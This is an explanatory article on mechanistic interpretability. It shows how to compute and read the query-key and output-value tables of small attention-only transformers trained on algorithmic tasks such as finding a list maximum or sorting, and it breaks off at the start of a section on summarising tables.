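# Query-key and output-value circuit analysis of small algorithmic transformers

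## Small transformers and the two circuits of an attention head

Query-key and output-value circuit analysis is a method of reading a small transformer's weights to find out how it solves a task. A transformer is the type of neural network behind present-day language models, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to recover the procedure a network carries out, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out the method in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They claim little novelty for the algebra, which they assume other researchers already knew. Their contribution was to use it to explain particular models.

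The method works best on algorithmic tasks, which have an exact rule and a small vocabulary, such as sorting a list or adding two numbers. Training provides the model with many inputs and their correct answers, but not the rule. If the trained model answers nearly every input correctly, its weights must contain some procedure that produces those answers. Reverse-engineering the model means describing that procedure in terms a person can follow, then showing that the weights carry it out.

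A model that finds the largest of four numbers is useful to study because a researcher can check everything about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 models to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, each from a different random starting point. There are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a model on every one. The average accuracy over all those lists was 99.92%. By the dimensions they give, each model has 8,320 weights, few enough to print. Because the right answer is always known, researchers can detect a wrong theory of the model, which will predict an output the model does not give or an internal number that is not there.

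Knowing the task is not enough to know how a model performs it, though. Gross and colleagues point out that models with similar training and performance can still have significantly different weights. Finding the procedure a particular model uses therefore requires examining its weights.

### What a transformer computes

The input to a transformer is a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of a word in a language model, and an integer in the task above. The model turns each token into a vector by looking up its row in the embedding matrix W_E. If we write the token as a "one-hot" vector t, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else, this lookup is the matrix product t W_E.

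That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each position of the sequence. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers added. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns this final vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible output token. The token with the highest logit is the model's answer.

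Layers come in two kinds. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. An attention layer moves information between positions and consists of one or more attention heads working in parallel. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers because the non-linear step prevents the algebra that follows. They therefore mostly studied attention-only models, which have no MLP layers. They also left layer normalisation (a rescaling step) and the encoding of positions out of the basic derivation.

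A head has four weight matrices. Let x_i be the residual stream at position i, as a row vector. The head computes a query at position i, and a key and a value at every position j that it may draw on:

q_i = x_i W_Q,  k_j = x_j W_K,  v_j = x_j W_V

The attention score from i to j is the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function turns the scores from position i into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The exponential makes a modest difference in score into a large difference in weight. The weights A_ij form the attention pattern, and "position i attends to position j" means only that A_ij is large. In the models discussed here, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

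Finally the head averages the values with these weights, multiplies by its output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

head output at i = (Σ_j A_ij v_j) W_O

Textbooks usually describe attention with several heads as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head and summing the separate head outputs. Each head in a layer therefore makes its own addition to the residual stream, so a researcher can study the heads one at a time.

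### From four matrices to two tables

Substitute the definitions of query and key into the dot product, leaving aside the constant divisor, and it reads

q_i k_j^T = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T

Attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_K^T. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K, for example, changes the queries and keys but leaves every attention score the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) contains a short proof of the general case: for any invertible matrix P, replacing W_Q with W_Q P and W_K with W_K P^-T leaves the scores and the attention pattern unchanged, because P and its inverse cancel in the product. A single entry of W_Q therefore means nothing by itself, and two heads can behave identically even if their query matrices have no visible resemblance.

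W_V and W_O also matter only through their product, because each A_ij is a number and the head's output is therefore Σ_j A_ij x_j W_V W_O. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) concludes that the two products completely determine the head's behaviour. It also describes an ambiguity between heads that the products do not remove. If two heads have the same W_Q W_K^T, they can split a single W_V W_O between them in any proportion, such as 30 to 70 or 50 to 50, without changing the sum of their outputs.

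Models with rotary position embeddings rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before comparing them, so the score depends on a different product for each distance between two tokens. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that P leaves all of these products unchanged only if it is limited to a rotation and a rescaling within each pair of dimensions. The products are still the right thing to look at.

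This multiplied-out form is useful for analyzing a model but inefficient for running one. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream typically has 768 dimensions and each head has 64, so W_Q W_K^T has 589,824 entries, while W_Q and W_K together have 98,304. The product carries no more information than the two factors, since its rank is at most 64.

And it is not quite readable yet, because W_Q W_K^T acts on residual-stream vectors, and the coordinates of those vectors have no fixed meaning either. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same model. Tokens, on the other hand, do have a meaning. In the first layer the residual stream is still just the embedding, x = t W_E, which gives

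attention score from i to j (before scaling) = t_i (W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T) t_j^T

The matrix in brackets is the query-key (QK) circuit. It has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The one-hot vectors on either side select the entry in the row of the query token (the token at the attending position) and the column of the key token, or source token (the token that it might attend to).

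For the other product, the useful extension runs from the source token's embedding all the way to the logits:

W_E W_V W_O W_U

The output-value (OV) circuit is a matrix whose rows are source tokens and whose columns are output tokens. Each entry is how much the head would raise or lower that output token's logit if it attended only to that source token.

With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, each table has 4,096 entries and fits on a page as a coloured grid. The language models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one OV table had some 2.5 billion entries. This difference in size is much of the reason for using small algorithmic models.

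Papers use two conventions for these formulas, which are easy to confuse. Gross and colleagues treat vectors as rows, as does *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). In their course notes, *Formulation* (2024), Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii warn that mathematicians may find the row convention confusing. Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns, so each of their weight matrices is the transpose of the matrix with the same name in the row convention. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), which bases its analysis on the same two tables, also uses columns.

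| Table | Vectors as rows | Form in Elhage and colleagues | Effect on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T | W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E | none: rows are query tokens in both |
| OV circuit | W_E W_V W_O W_U | W_U W_O W_V W_E | flipped: rows become output tokens |
| Direct path | W_E W_U | W_U W_E | flipped: rows become output tokens |

The change of convention affects only the notation for the QK circuit, but it transposes the OV circuit. A head that copies tokens has a bright diagonal in its OV table, and transposing the table leaves the diagonal unchanged, so a reader can swap the axes and not notice until an off-diagonal entry matters.

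### One layer as a sum of paths

The two tables describe one head. To get from there to the whole of a one-layer attention-only model takes a single step. The final residual stream at position i is the token's own embedding plus what the heads added. Multiply that sum by W_U and distribute:

logits at i = t_i W_E W_U + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij t_j W_E W_V^h W_O^h W_U

where h runs over the heads. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, since each term is one route from an input token to the output. The term W_E W_U is the direct path, on which a token affects the logits at its own position without passing through any head. A transformer with no layers at all consists of this term alone, and the best it can do is to guess the next token from the present one. In a language model the direct path often helps with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". Every other term is an OV table weighted by an attention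 pattern, and the QK table sits inside the pattern.

A hypothetical model has three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, one head, and a direct path of zero. Its task is to output the largest number in a list at the last position. Every row of its QK table is 0, 3, 6 (after scaling), so larger tokens get higher scores whatever the query token is. Its OV table has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. On the list 1, 2, 0, the query token is the final 0, and the scores are 3, 6 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.047, 0.950 and 0.002. The OV table turns the weights into logits of about 9.50 for token 2, 0.47 for token 1 and 0.02 for token 0, so the model correctly outputs 2.

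Everything in this calculation is linear except the softmax, which affects only the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model once to record every head's attention pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because each source token contributes its row of the OV table times a fixed weight and the contributions add up. Loftus and colleagues make the same observation in their notes.

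In a one-layer model, the QK circuit alone determines the attention pattern. Given that pattern, the OV circuit and the direct path determine all of the logits. Changing the QK table can change how much attention a source token receives, but not what the token contributes per unit of attention. This is why the two circuits are studied separately.

A model with a frozen attention pattern is exact for the input that produced the pattern, but only roughly approximates the original model on other inputs. In the example, replacing the first token with a 0 changes the list to 0, 2, 0. With the old pattern frozen, token 0 now gets a logit of about 0.50. If the model recomputes the pattern, the new first token scores 0 instead of 3 and loses nearly all its weight, so token 0 gets a logit of about 0.05.

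### Skip-trigrams and their errors

If the QK table has a high entry for a query token and a source token, and the OV table has a high entry for that source token and an output token, the head raises the output token's logit whenever the query token is the current token and the source token appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, written [source] … [query] [output]. They describe a one-layer attention-only model as a collection of skip-trigrams together with the two-token statistics of the direct path.

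Many of the patterns found in these heads depend on how text is split into tokens. The name " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph", which completes the name. Other patterns encode facts. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", a head raises the logit of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset".

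The form also predicts that a head that raises two correct triples with the same source token can raise incorrect mixtures of them too. A head stores one table for source and query and another for source and output, rather than a separate number for each triple. Its effect is roughly a product of the two, f(source, query, output) = f₁(source, query) × f₂(source, output). For example, to help with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a head must attend strongly to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV row for "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". The same row applies whichever token is attending. If the attention weight is 0.5 from either preposition and the row adds 4 to both output tokens, all four combinations go up by 2, including "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

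No setting of that one head avoids the problem. Another head could compensate, or the direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues report that they frequently saw such bugs in the weights of their models. They think the trade-off is probably a good one for the model, but they did not measure how much it hurts performance. The result is interesting because output like "keep it in bay" looks like random nonsense to someone who sees only the text, and the two tables show why it becomes more likely.

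The skip-trigram reading has its own weakness because it treats source tokens as independent, while the softmax makes them compete for attention weights that sum to one. In the three-token example, the skip-trigram "1 … 0 → 1" adds about 9.5 to the logit of token 1 when the list is 1, 0, but only 0.47 when the list is 1, 2, 0, even though the table entries are the same. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the available source tokens. This dependence matters more than a footnote suggests, because it lets a one-layer model compute things that no sum of independent skip-trigrams can.

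Suppose the first token of a list is a or b, the second is c or d, and a fixed query token follows. The right answer is "yes" for a, c and for b, d, and "no" for a, d and for b, c. If each token contributed a fixed positive or negative amount toward "yes", the amounts would have to sum to a positive number over the two "yes" lists and a negative number over the two "no" lists. This is impossible, because both sums count a, b, c and d once each and are therefore equal. Two attention heads can solve the task. The first gives almost all its attention to b when b is present, and its OV row for b is all zeros, so it contributes nothing. When a is present instead, the head ignores a and reads c as "yes" and d as "no". The second head attends to a and contributes nothing when a is present; when b is present, it ignores b and reads c as "no" and d as "yes". Examined alone, the first head's entry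 for b would seem to do nothing, but a high attention score for b keeps the head from attending to c or d.

Elhage and colleagues write that whether they have "fully understood" one-layer models depends on what the phrase means. They say they understand such a model in the way one might understand a giant linear regression or a large database. Every parameter has a meaning in terms of tokens, so there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery" in the model. But without some way of summarising its tables, they are far too large for anyone to hold in their head.

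The first half of that answer seems a little generous, because the softmax can make a parameter's role depend on its competitors, in which case its own row and column don't fully explain it. The second half is mostly about size, which is much less of a problem for an algorithmic task with 64 tokens. Two of the listed difficulties do apply to small models. A zero in one head's table may only mean that another head already performs that function. QK entries in different rows are also not comparable. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so only differences within a row matter, and a score of 5 in one row and 3 in another doesn't show which query token attends more strongly to its source.

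## Choosing a model and computing its tables

A researcher who trains a model to analyze it can make the analysis much easier by choosing a task and architecture that make its tables smaller or more exact. Most of these choices give up some realism or accuracy.

### The task and its inputs

The vocabulary size determines the size of the tables and, together with the input length, the number of inputs to check. Gross and colleagues used lists of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could feasibly run a model on every list. They estimate that this takes about 2^47 floating-point operations per model. Adding a fifth number would multiply the number of lists by 64.

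Checking every input matters because a sample can miss rare failures. Qi and Zhong trained several small sorting models in January 2023. One sorted every list correctly in their first tests, but they then generated another million lists and found two that it got wrong. Given one 0 and seven 9s, it put a 5 in second place. For another model, they limited the input to ten different numbers from 0 to 14. There are only 3,003 such sets, so they could test every set, though not in every order, and the model made no mistakes. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, also sorted lists of ten different numbers, but drew them from 0 to 50. That allows about 12.8 billion sets, so sampling is the practical option.

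A small change in the rule can make a model much harder to interpret. These sorting models output one number at a time. If the numbers are all different, the next one is the smallest number in the list that's larger than the current one. If numbers can repeat, the next one may be the same number again, so the current number isn't enough to determine it. When Qi and Zhong allowed repeats, a model of the same kind sorted only 98.6% of random lists. They suspected that it mixed two algorithms, but wrote that they were "not 100% sure".

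How often each kind of input appears in training also matters, because training has little effect on table entries that it rarely uses. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the QK tables of a two-head sorting model into nine regions. Four regions each accounted for 11% to 30% of the training data and had average losses of 0.022 to 0.037. Three others each accounted for less than 0.5% and had average losses of 0.30 to 0.62. These three regions cover pairs of numbers that are far apart and so are rarely neighbours in a sorted list. An irregular patch in a heat map may therefore reflect the training data more than the algorithm.

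### The parts of the model

A model with one layer and one head is the easiest to analyze because it has only one QK table and one OV table. Each additional head adds two more tables, and the heads may divide the task between them. A second layer makes the analysis harder because its input includes the first layer's output as well as the token embeddings. It makes sense to start with the smallest model and add heads or layers only if it fails to solve the task.

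The width of the residual stream limits the rank of the tables. In the models of Gross and colleagues, the stream has 32 dimensions for 64 tokens, so the OV table has a rank of at most 32. A table with 64 non-zero entries on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has a rank of 64, so even a head that copies its source token must have some non-zero entries off the diagonal. A wider stream removes this limit but adds weights. It can also improve accuracy. Qi and Zhong, whose models have 56 dimensions and about 15,000 weights, found that larger models did better.

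No single matrix product describes an MLP layer, so most models built for this kind of analysis leave it out. Some tasks that seem to need an MLP layer can be solved without one. For example, one public practice model that classifies a running total as positive, negative or zero has an MLP layer. Dan Wilhelm, who analysed it, showed that a model without one could also reach 100% accuracy, though with a higher loss.

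Position embeddings are learned vectors, one for each position, that a model adds to the token embeddings. To add two numbers digit by digit, a model needs some way to tell the digits apart by place. The largest number in a list does not depend on the list's order, so a researcher could drop the position embeddings for that task and have fewer tables to read.

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the loss enough. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed weight decay, their tables became noisier. When they removed layer normalisation, the rescaling step, their model learned more slowly, which is a reason to keep layer normalisation even though it makes the tables inexact.

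Finally, an analyst can't tell from one trained model which features come from the task and which from the seed, the random starting point. Gross and colleagues interpreted one of their 151 models in detail, expressed their findings as summary statistics, and computed those statistics for all 151. They also tried their methods on 604 more models with other list lengths.

### Public practice models

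A beginner does not need to train a model, because two collections of small trained models are public. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) is a series of problems that accompanies ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. Each problem provides a model and its task, and the solver has to explain the mechanism in terms of the heads' QK and OV circuits and give evidence. The series started in July 2023 with a model that recognises palindromes and has five later problems.

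The second collection is *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series from Bau Lab at Northeastern University that was inspired by McDougall's. Its puzzle *Max of List* (2026) provides two models, and *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) provides one. The series then paused for the summer, and the next puzzle is due in September 2026.

| Date | Task | Attention layers and heads | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Find the first character that has occurred only once so far | 2 layers, 3 heads each | Layer normalisation |
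| September 2023 | Add two numbers, digit by digit | 2 layers, 3 heads each | Layer normalisation, weight decay |
| October 2023 | Sort a list | 1 layer, 2 heads | Layer normalisation, weight decay |
| November 2023 | Classify a running total as positive, negative or zero | 1 layer, 1 head | One MLP layer, weight decay |
| January 2024 | Find the shift used in a Caesar cipher | 2 layers, 2 heads each | Attention in both directions, weight decay |
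| April 2026 | Find the largest number, from 0 to 9 | 1 layer | One token per number |
| April 2026 | Find the largest number, from 0 to 99 | 2 layers | One token per digit |
| May 2026 | Count the different symbols in a sequence of ten | 2 layers, 4 heads each | No position embeddings or layer normalisation |

The October 2023 model and the first of the April 2026 models are the best ones to start with. In *Mech Interp Challenge*, the post that introduced the October problem, McDougall expected solvers to fully reverse-engineer the model and construct inputs that make it fail. Later research used the same set-up. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* gives the set-up's dimensions as 96 for the residual stream and 48 for each head, matching the baseline model of Urdshals and Urdshals.

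*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a solver's write-up of the May 2026 model, gives a residual stream of 32 dimensions and a vocabulary of 22 tokens. These sizes account for all 9,600 of the model's weights. The embedding and unembedding have 22 × 32 = 704 each, and the two layers, with four 32 × 32 matrices each, have 8,192 together. The model therefore has no biases, and the first step below is unnecessary when computing its tables.

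In other challenges, the solver has to find something different. Acelas, in *Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, designed three automatically scored challenges whose answers are either a labelling rule or a file of model weights. Stephen Casper set one that withholds the rule used to produce the training labels. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* explains how his network assigns labels but does not recover the original rule, and argues that the network never learned it. A solver who knows the rule can at least tell whether a strange output is an error.

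### Folding biases and layer normalisation

Many models add a constant vector, or bias, after each matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues omit biases because an equivalent model can do without them: give the residual stream one more dimension that always holds a 1, and put the biases into the weights that read it. In an attention head it is more informative to expand the product. With biases b_Q and b_K, the score before scaling is

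(x_i W_Q + b_Q)(x_j W_K + b_K)^T = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T + b_Q W_K^T x_j^T + (x_i W_Q + b_Q) b_K^T

The last term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, and the key bias has no effect on attention. The query bias does affect attention, because it raises or lowers a given key's score by the same amount for every query. On the output side, the attention weights sum to one, so the value bias adds the same vector, b_V W_O W_U, to the output logits wherever the head attends.

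Layer normalisation usually comes at the start of each layer and once more before the unembedding. It replaces a vector x with

LN(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + s

where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the vector's entries, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and g and s are learned vectors. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by g are both linear, so one can fold them into the next weight matrix. The shift s becomes a bias. Only the division by σ(x) remains, which is why Elhage and colleagues say that layer normalisation merges into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling".

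### Separating token from position

With position embeddings, the residual stream at the start of the first layer is a token vector plus a position vector. Gross and colleagues use this to split each circuit into a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on the position. Let P be the matrix of position vectors, P_avg their average, and P_last the vector for the final position, where the model gives its answer. Define

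E_q = W_E + P_last,  E_k = W_E + P_avg,  P_k = P − P_avg

with P_last and P_avg added to every row of W_E. The sum of a token's row in E_k and a position's row in P_k is exactly the original vector, so the split involves no approximation. It gives five tables for a one-layer, one-head model:

| Table | Formula | Size for 64 tokens and 4 positions | Meaning of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | E_q W_Q W_K^T E_k^T | 64 × 64 | Score from a query token to a key token |
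| EQKP | E_q W_Q W_K^T P_k^T | 64 × 4 | Addition to that score for the key's position |
| EVOU | E_k W_V W_O W_U | 64 × 64 | Effect of attending to a source token on an output token's logit |
| PVOU | P_k W_V W_O W_U | 4 × 64 | Addition to that effect for the source's position |
| EU | E_q W_U | 64 × 64 | Effect of the query token on a logit by the direct path |

The names list the matrices in order. For each token in a list, the attention score is the token's entry in the query token's row of EQKE plus the entry of EQKP for its position, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax turns these scores into weights. The model's reconstructed output is the weighted average of the matching rows of EVOU plus PVOU, added to the query token's row of EU.

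Moving the average position vector into the token tables keeps the position tables from looking more important than they are. Suppose four positions add 10.1, 9.9, 10.2 and 9.8 to the scores. The softmax responds only to the differences between these numbers, so their average of 10 has no effect. Moving it out leaves 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2.

A sorting model gives an answer at many positions, and E_q differs at each, so Qi and Zhong drew a separate QK table for each query position. They found the same overall pattern in all of them.

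The pseudocode below shows the computation, where @ is matrix multiplication and C is the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean. The fold step applies only to models with layer normalisation.

```
fold(W, b, g, s) = C @ diag(g) @ W,  b + s @ W

W_Q, b_Q = fold(W_Q, b_Q, g1, s1)      # likewise W_K and W_V
W_U, b_U = fold(W_U, b_U, g2, s2)

E_q = W_E + P[last]
E_k = W_E + mean(P)
P_k = P - mean(P)

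Q    = E_q @ W_Q + b_Q
EQKE = Q @ W_K.T @ E_k.T / sqrt(d_head)
EQKP = Q @ W_K.T @ P_k.T / sqrt(d_head)
EVOU = E_k @ W_V @ W_O @ W_U
PVOU = P_k @ W_V @ W_O @ W_U
EU   = (E_q + b_V @ W_O + b_O) @ W_U   # b_U stays separate

for each table: subtract each row's mean, then plot
```

The division by sqrt(d_head) is easy to forget, and some papers define the QK table without it. With 32 dimensions per head, the divisor is about 5.66. If two keys' scores differ by 5.66 in an unscaled table, the higher-scoring key gets about 2.7 times as much attention. A reader who assumed the table was already scaled would expect a factor of about 286.

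The code matches the way TransformerLens, a widely used library for this kind of analysis, stores its matrices. Qi and Zhong warned in 2023 that the library cached W_Q and the other matrices, so tables computed during training could use outdated weights.

### Why the rows need centring

The last step in the code removes numbers that don't affect the model's behaviour. The softmax cancels any constant c added to a whole row of a QK table. Here are two scaled QK tables for a vocabulary of three tokens. Each row lists the scores for key tokens 0, 1 and 2, and the attention weights are for a list that contains each token once.

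| Query token | First table | Second table | Attention in both | Centred row in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −3, −2, −1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | −1, 0, 1 |

These look nothing alike as heat maps. The first has vertical bands that brighten from left to right, while the second has horizontal bands, with a bright bottom row and a dark middle one. In the second, query tokens 1 and 2 both give key token 0 a weight of 0.09, although their scores for it are −3 and 10. Reading down that column could wrongly suggest that query token 2 attends to key token 0 far more strongly.

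Subtracting each row's mean makes the two tables identical. This works whenever two rows differ only by a constant, because adding c to a row also adds c to its mean. Conversely, two tables that give the same attention on every list must have the same centred rows, because the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio between their attention weights. One should therefore centre the rows of QK tables before comparing them. One can then compare query tokens by the size of the gaps within their rows. A row of −2, 0, 2 gives its top key a weight of 0.87 on the same list, so that query token does attend more sharply.

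Qi and Zhong used a different convention, shifting each row so that its highest score was 0. This makes it easy to see how far each key's score is below the highest, but an error in the highest score shifts every score in the row. Either convention works if applied to both tables.

Centring the columns of a QK table would be a mistake. In the first table above, it would turn every entry into 0 and erase the preference for larger tokens.

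In the OV table, adding a constant c to a source token's row adds c times that token's attention weight to every logit. The output softmax cancels this shift, so centring the rows is safe here too. The split between the OV table and the direct path is also ambiguous. Since the attention weights sum to one, adding the same vector to every row of EVOU and subtracting it from every row of EU leaves the logits unchanged. When comparing seeds, one can subtract the average row of EVOU from each of its rows and add it to every row of EU, but removing it without adding it to EU would change the model's answers.

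Centred tables are also better than W_Q and W_K for comparing seeds, because matching invertible changes to the two matrices leave their product unchanged.

### The error from layer normalisation

Folding leaves out the division by σ(x), so the scores in the QK table can differ from the model's actual scores. If σ is 2 for a query's vector, the actual scores in its row are half those in the table. The order of the keys stays the same, but attention is less sharp. For example, halving the gap between two scores from 2 to 1 lowers the ratio of their attention weights from about 7.4 to 2.7. If σ varies between keys, the order can change too. If two keys have scores of 4 and 5 in the table and σ values of 1 and 2, their actual scores are 4 and 2.5, so the model attends more to the key with the lower score in the table.

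This error is avoidable in the first layer. The vectors there depend only on the token and its position, so one can compute σ for each combination and divide by it before multiplying out. With 64 tokens and 4 positions, there are only 256 combinations. However, the result no longer splits exactly into token and position tables, because σ depends on both together.

The normalisation before the unembedding is harder to handle because its σ depends on everything the heads have added, and so on the whole input. It divides all the logits at a position by σ before the bias b_U is added. Suppose the tables give two output tokens 6 and 4, and there is no bias. If σ is 2, the logits are 3 and 2, and the first token has a probability of 0.73. If σ is 0.5, they are 12 and 8, and the probability is 0.98. Here σ changes the model's confidence but not its answer. With a bias, σ can change the answer too.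 If b_U adds 2 to the second token, the logits are 3 and 4 in the first case and 12 and 10 in the second. The code therefore keeps b_U separate.

How much this matters depends on how much σ varies between inputs, which a researcher can measure by running the model. The formulas Urdshals and Urdshals give for their tables have no term for σ, although their baseline model uses layer normalisation. Their heat maps can show which tokens a head copies, but not the exact logits for a particular list. Gross and colleagues, who wanted to prove exact statements about accuracy, trained their models without layer normalisation and left models that have it to future work. Elhage and colleagues suggest replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which has a fixed scale after training and so can be folded completely into the weights.

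## Reading the heat maps of a one-head model

A heat map shows each entry of a table as a coloured cell. A few simple patterns make up much of what appears in the heat maps of small models, and each suggests an operation. In the descriptions below, brighter cells stand for higher numbers, and every row is centred. The top row and left-hand column correspond to token 0, so the cells that pair a token with itself run diagonally from the top left to the bottom right.

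Published figures don't all follow these conventions. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), for example, uses blue for positive values and red for negative ones. Plotting software also tends to scale the colours to the values in each table, so a table of tiny entries can look as striking as one of large entries. It helps to check the range of values before looking for patterns.

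### Patterns in the QK table

If the columns get steadily brighter from left to right, a key token's score rises with its value, and the head attends most to the largest token in the list. If they get darker, it attends most to the smallest. The steepness of the change determines how strongly the head favors that token. If each step up in value adds 0.1 to the score, a 40 gets only about 1.1 times as much attention as a 39, and the head blends the two. If each step adds 3, the 40 gets about 20 times as much.

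A bright diagonal means a query token gives its highest score to copies of itself. There is always at least one copy, because a position can attend to itself. In the list 5, 2, 9, 5, the final 5 splits its attention between the first and last positions, while in 5, 2, 9, 7, the final 7 attends to itself. To attend only to earlier copies, the head would also need information about position.

If the diagonal is dark, the head attends to tokens that differ from the query token. Suppose the diagonal entry is 5 below the rest of its row. On 5, 2, 9, 5, the 2 and the 9 get attention weights of about 0.497 each, and the two 5s get about 0.003 each. But on a list of four 5s, each 5 gets 0.25 despite its low score, because the weights must sum to one.

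A bright band just to the right of the diagonal means that each query token gives its highest score to the next value up, so a 5 attends to a 6. When the list has no 6, the rest of the row determines where the attention goes. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that sorts lists. Its scores are highest for keys slightly above the query and decrease as the keys get larger, so the head favours the smallest number in the list that is larger than the query.

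Finally, a flat table gives every key the same score, and the head averages over the whole list.

Other patterns occur, such as regularly spaced stripes in models that do arithmetic. Position tables follow the same rules as token tables. For example, in a table of query positions against key positions, a bright band just to the left of the diagonal means that each position attends to the one before it.

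### Patterns in the OV table

A bright diagonal in the OV table means that attending to a token raises that token's own logit more than any other, so the head copies what it attends to. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer language models devote much of their capacity to copying. Those heads also raise the logits of similar tokens, but by less.

A dark diagonal means the head suppresses the tokens it attends to. In language models, Elhage and colleagues noticed some heads that attend mainly to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read. They suggest that such heads may clear the residual stream of information that is no longer needed.

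A band beside the diagonal means something different in the OV table than in the QK table. In the QK table, a band to the right of the diagonal makes a 5 attend to a 6, which has to be in the list. In the OV table, the same band makes attending to a 5 raise the logit of 6, whether or not the list contains a 6. The direct path can also raise the logit of a number's successor, without any attention. Huang and colleagues found a band that does this in the direct path of a model that counts from one number to another, completing 12, 16 with 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. The model's attention heads control where the count begins and ends.

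### Combining the tables

Neither table describes an algorithm by itself. Each combination of patterns gives a different operation:

| QK pattern | With a bright OV diagonal | With a dark OV diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Columns brighten with the key's value | Raises the largest token | Lowers the largest token |
| Bright diagonal | Raises the query token | Lowers the query token |
| Dark diagonal | Raises tokens that differ from the query token | Lowers tokens that differ from the query token |
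| Band to the right of the diagonal | Raises the next value up, if present | Lowers the next value up, if present |
| Flat | Raises each token in proportion to its frequency | Lowers each token in proportion to its frequency |

For example, a flat QK table and a bright OV diagonal are enough to find the most frequent token. On the list a, b, a, c, the attention weights add up to 0.5 for a and 0.25 each for b and c. If the OV table has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the logits are 5, 2.5 and 2.5, so the model outputs a. Huang and colleagues found this procedure in a model trained on that task.

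They write such procedures in a small programming language in which each table becomes part of a line of code. The code below uses their notation for the model that finds the most frequent token and for one that finds the largest:

```
# Most frequent token: flat QK table, bright OV diagonal
a      = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits = project(inp=a, op=(inp==out))

# Largest token: brightening QK columns, bright OV diagonal
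s      = select(k=token, op=rising)
a      = aggregate(s=s, v=token)
logits = project(inp=a, op=(inp==out))
```

Here `select` computes attention scores, and `rising` stands for a list of numbers that increases with the key's value. `aggregate` applies the softmax and adds up the attention each token receives. An empty `s` means all scores are equal. In the `project` line, `inp==out` is a table with ones on the diagonal, which copies each token's share of attention to its own logit. A bright QK diagonal would be written as `k==q`. The two programs differ only in their scores, so a researcher could not tell them apart from the OV table alone.

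A plot of the attention pattern shows where a head attends but not what it writes. Given the list 12, 40, 7, 25, a head with steeply brightening QK columns puts nearly all its attention on 40. The head then raises the logit of 40 if the OV diagonal is bright, lowers it if the diagonal is dark, and has no effect if the OV table is all zeros. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that in transformers generally, one can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, but the value vector is a list of numbers that need not correspond to anything a person can name.

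*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* describes a second-layer head with a bright QK diagonal and a dark OV diagonal. Because the head works on vectors instead of tokens, these diagonals mean that it attends to vectors similar to the one at the current position and subtracts them. Every second vector in the sequence is similar, so the attention pattern looks like a checkerboard. Someone who saw only the checkerboard might easily guess that the head copies those vectors.

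### Summarising a table in numbers

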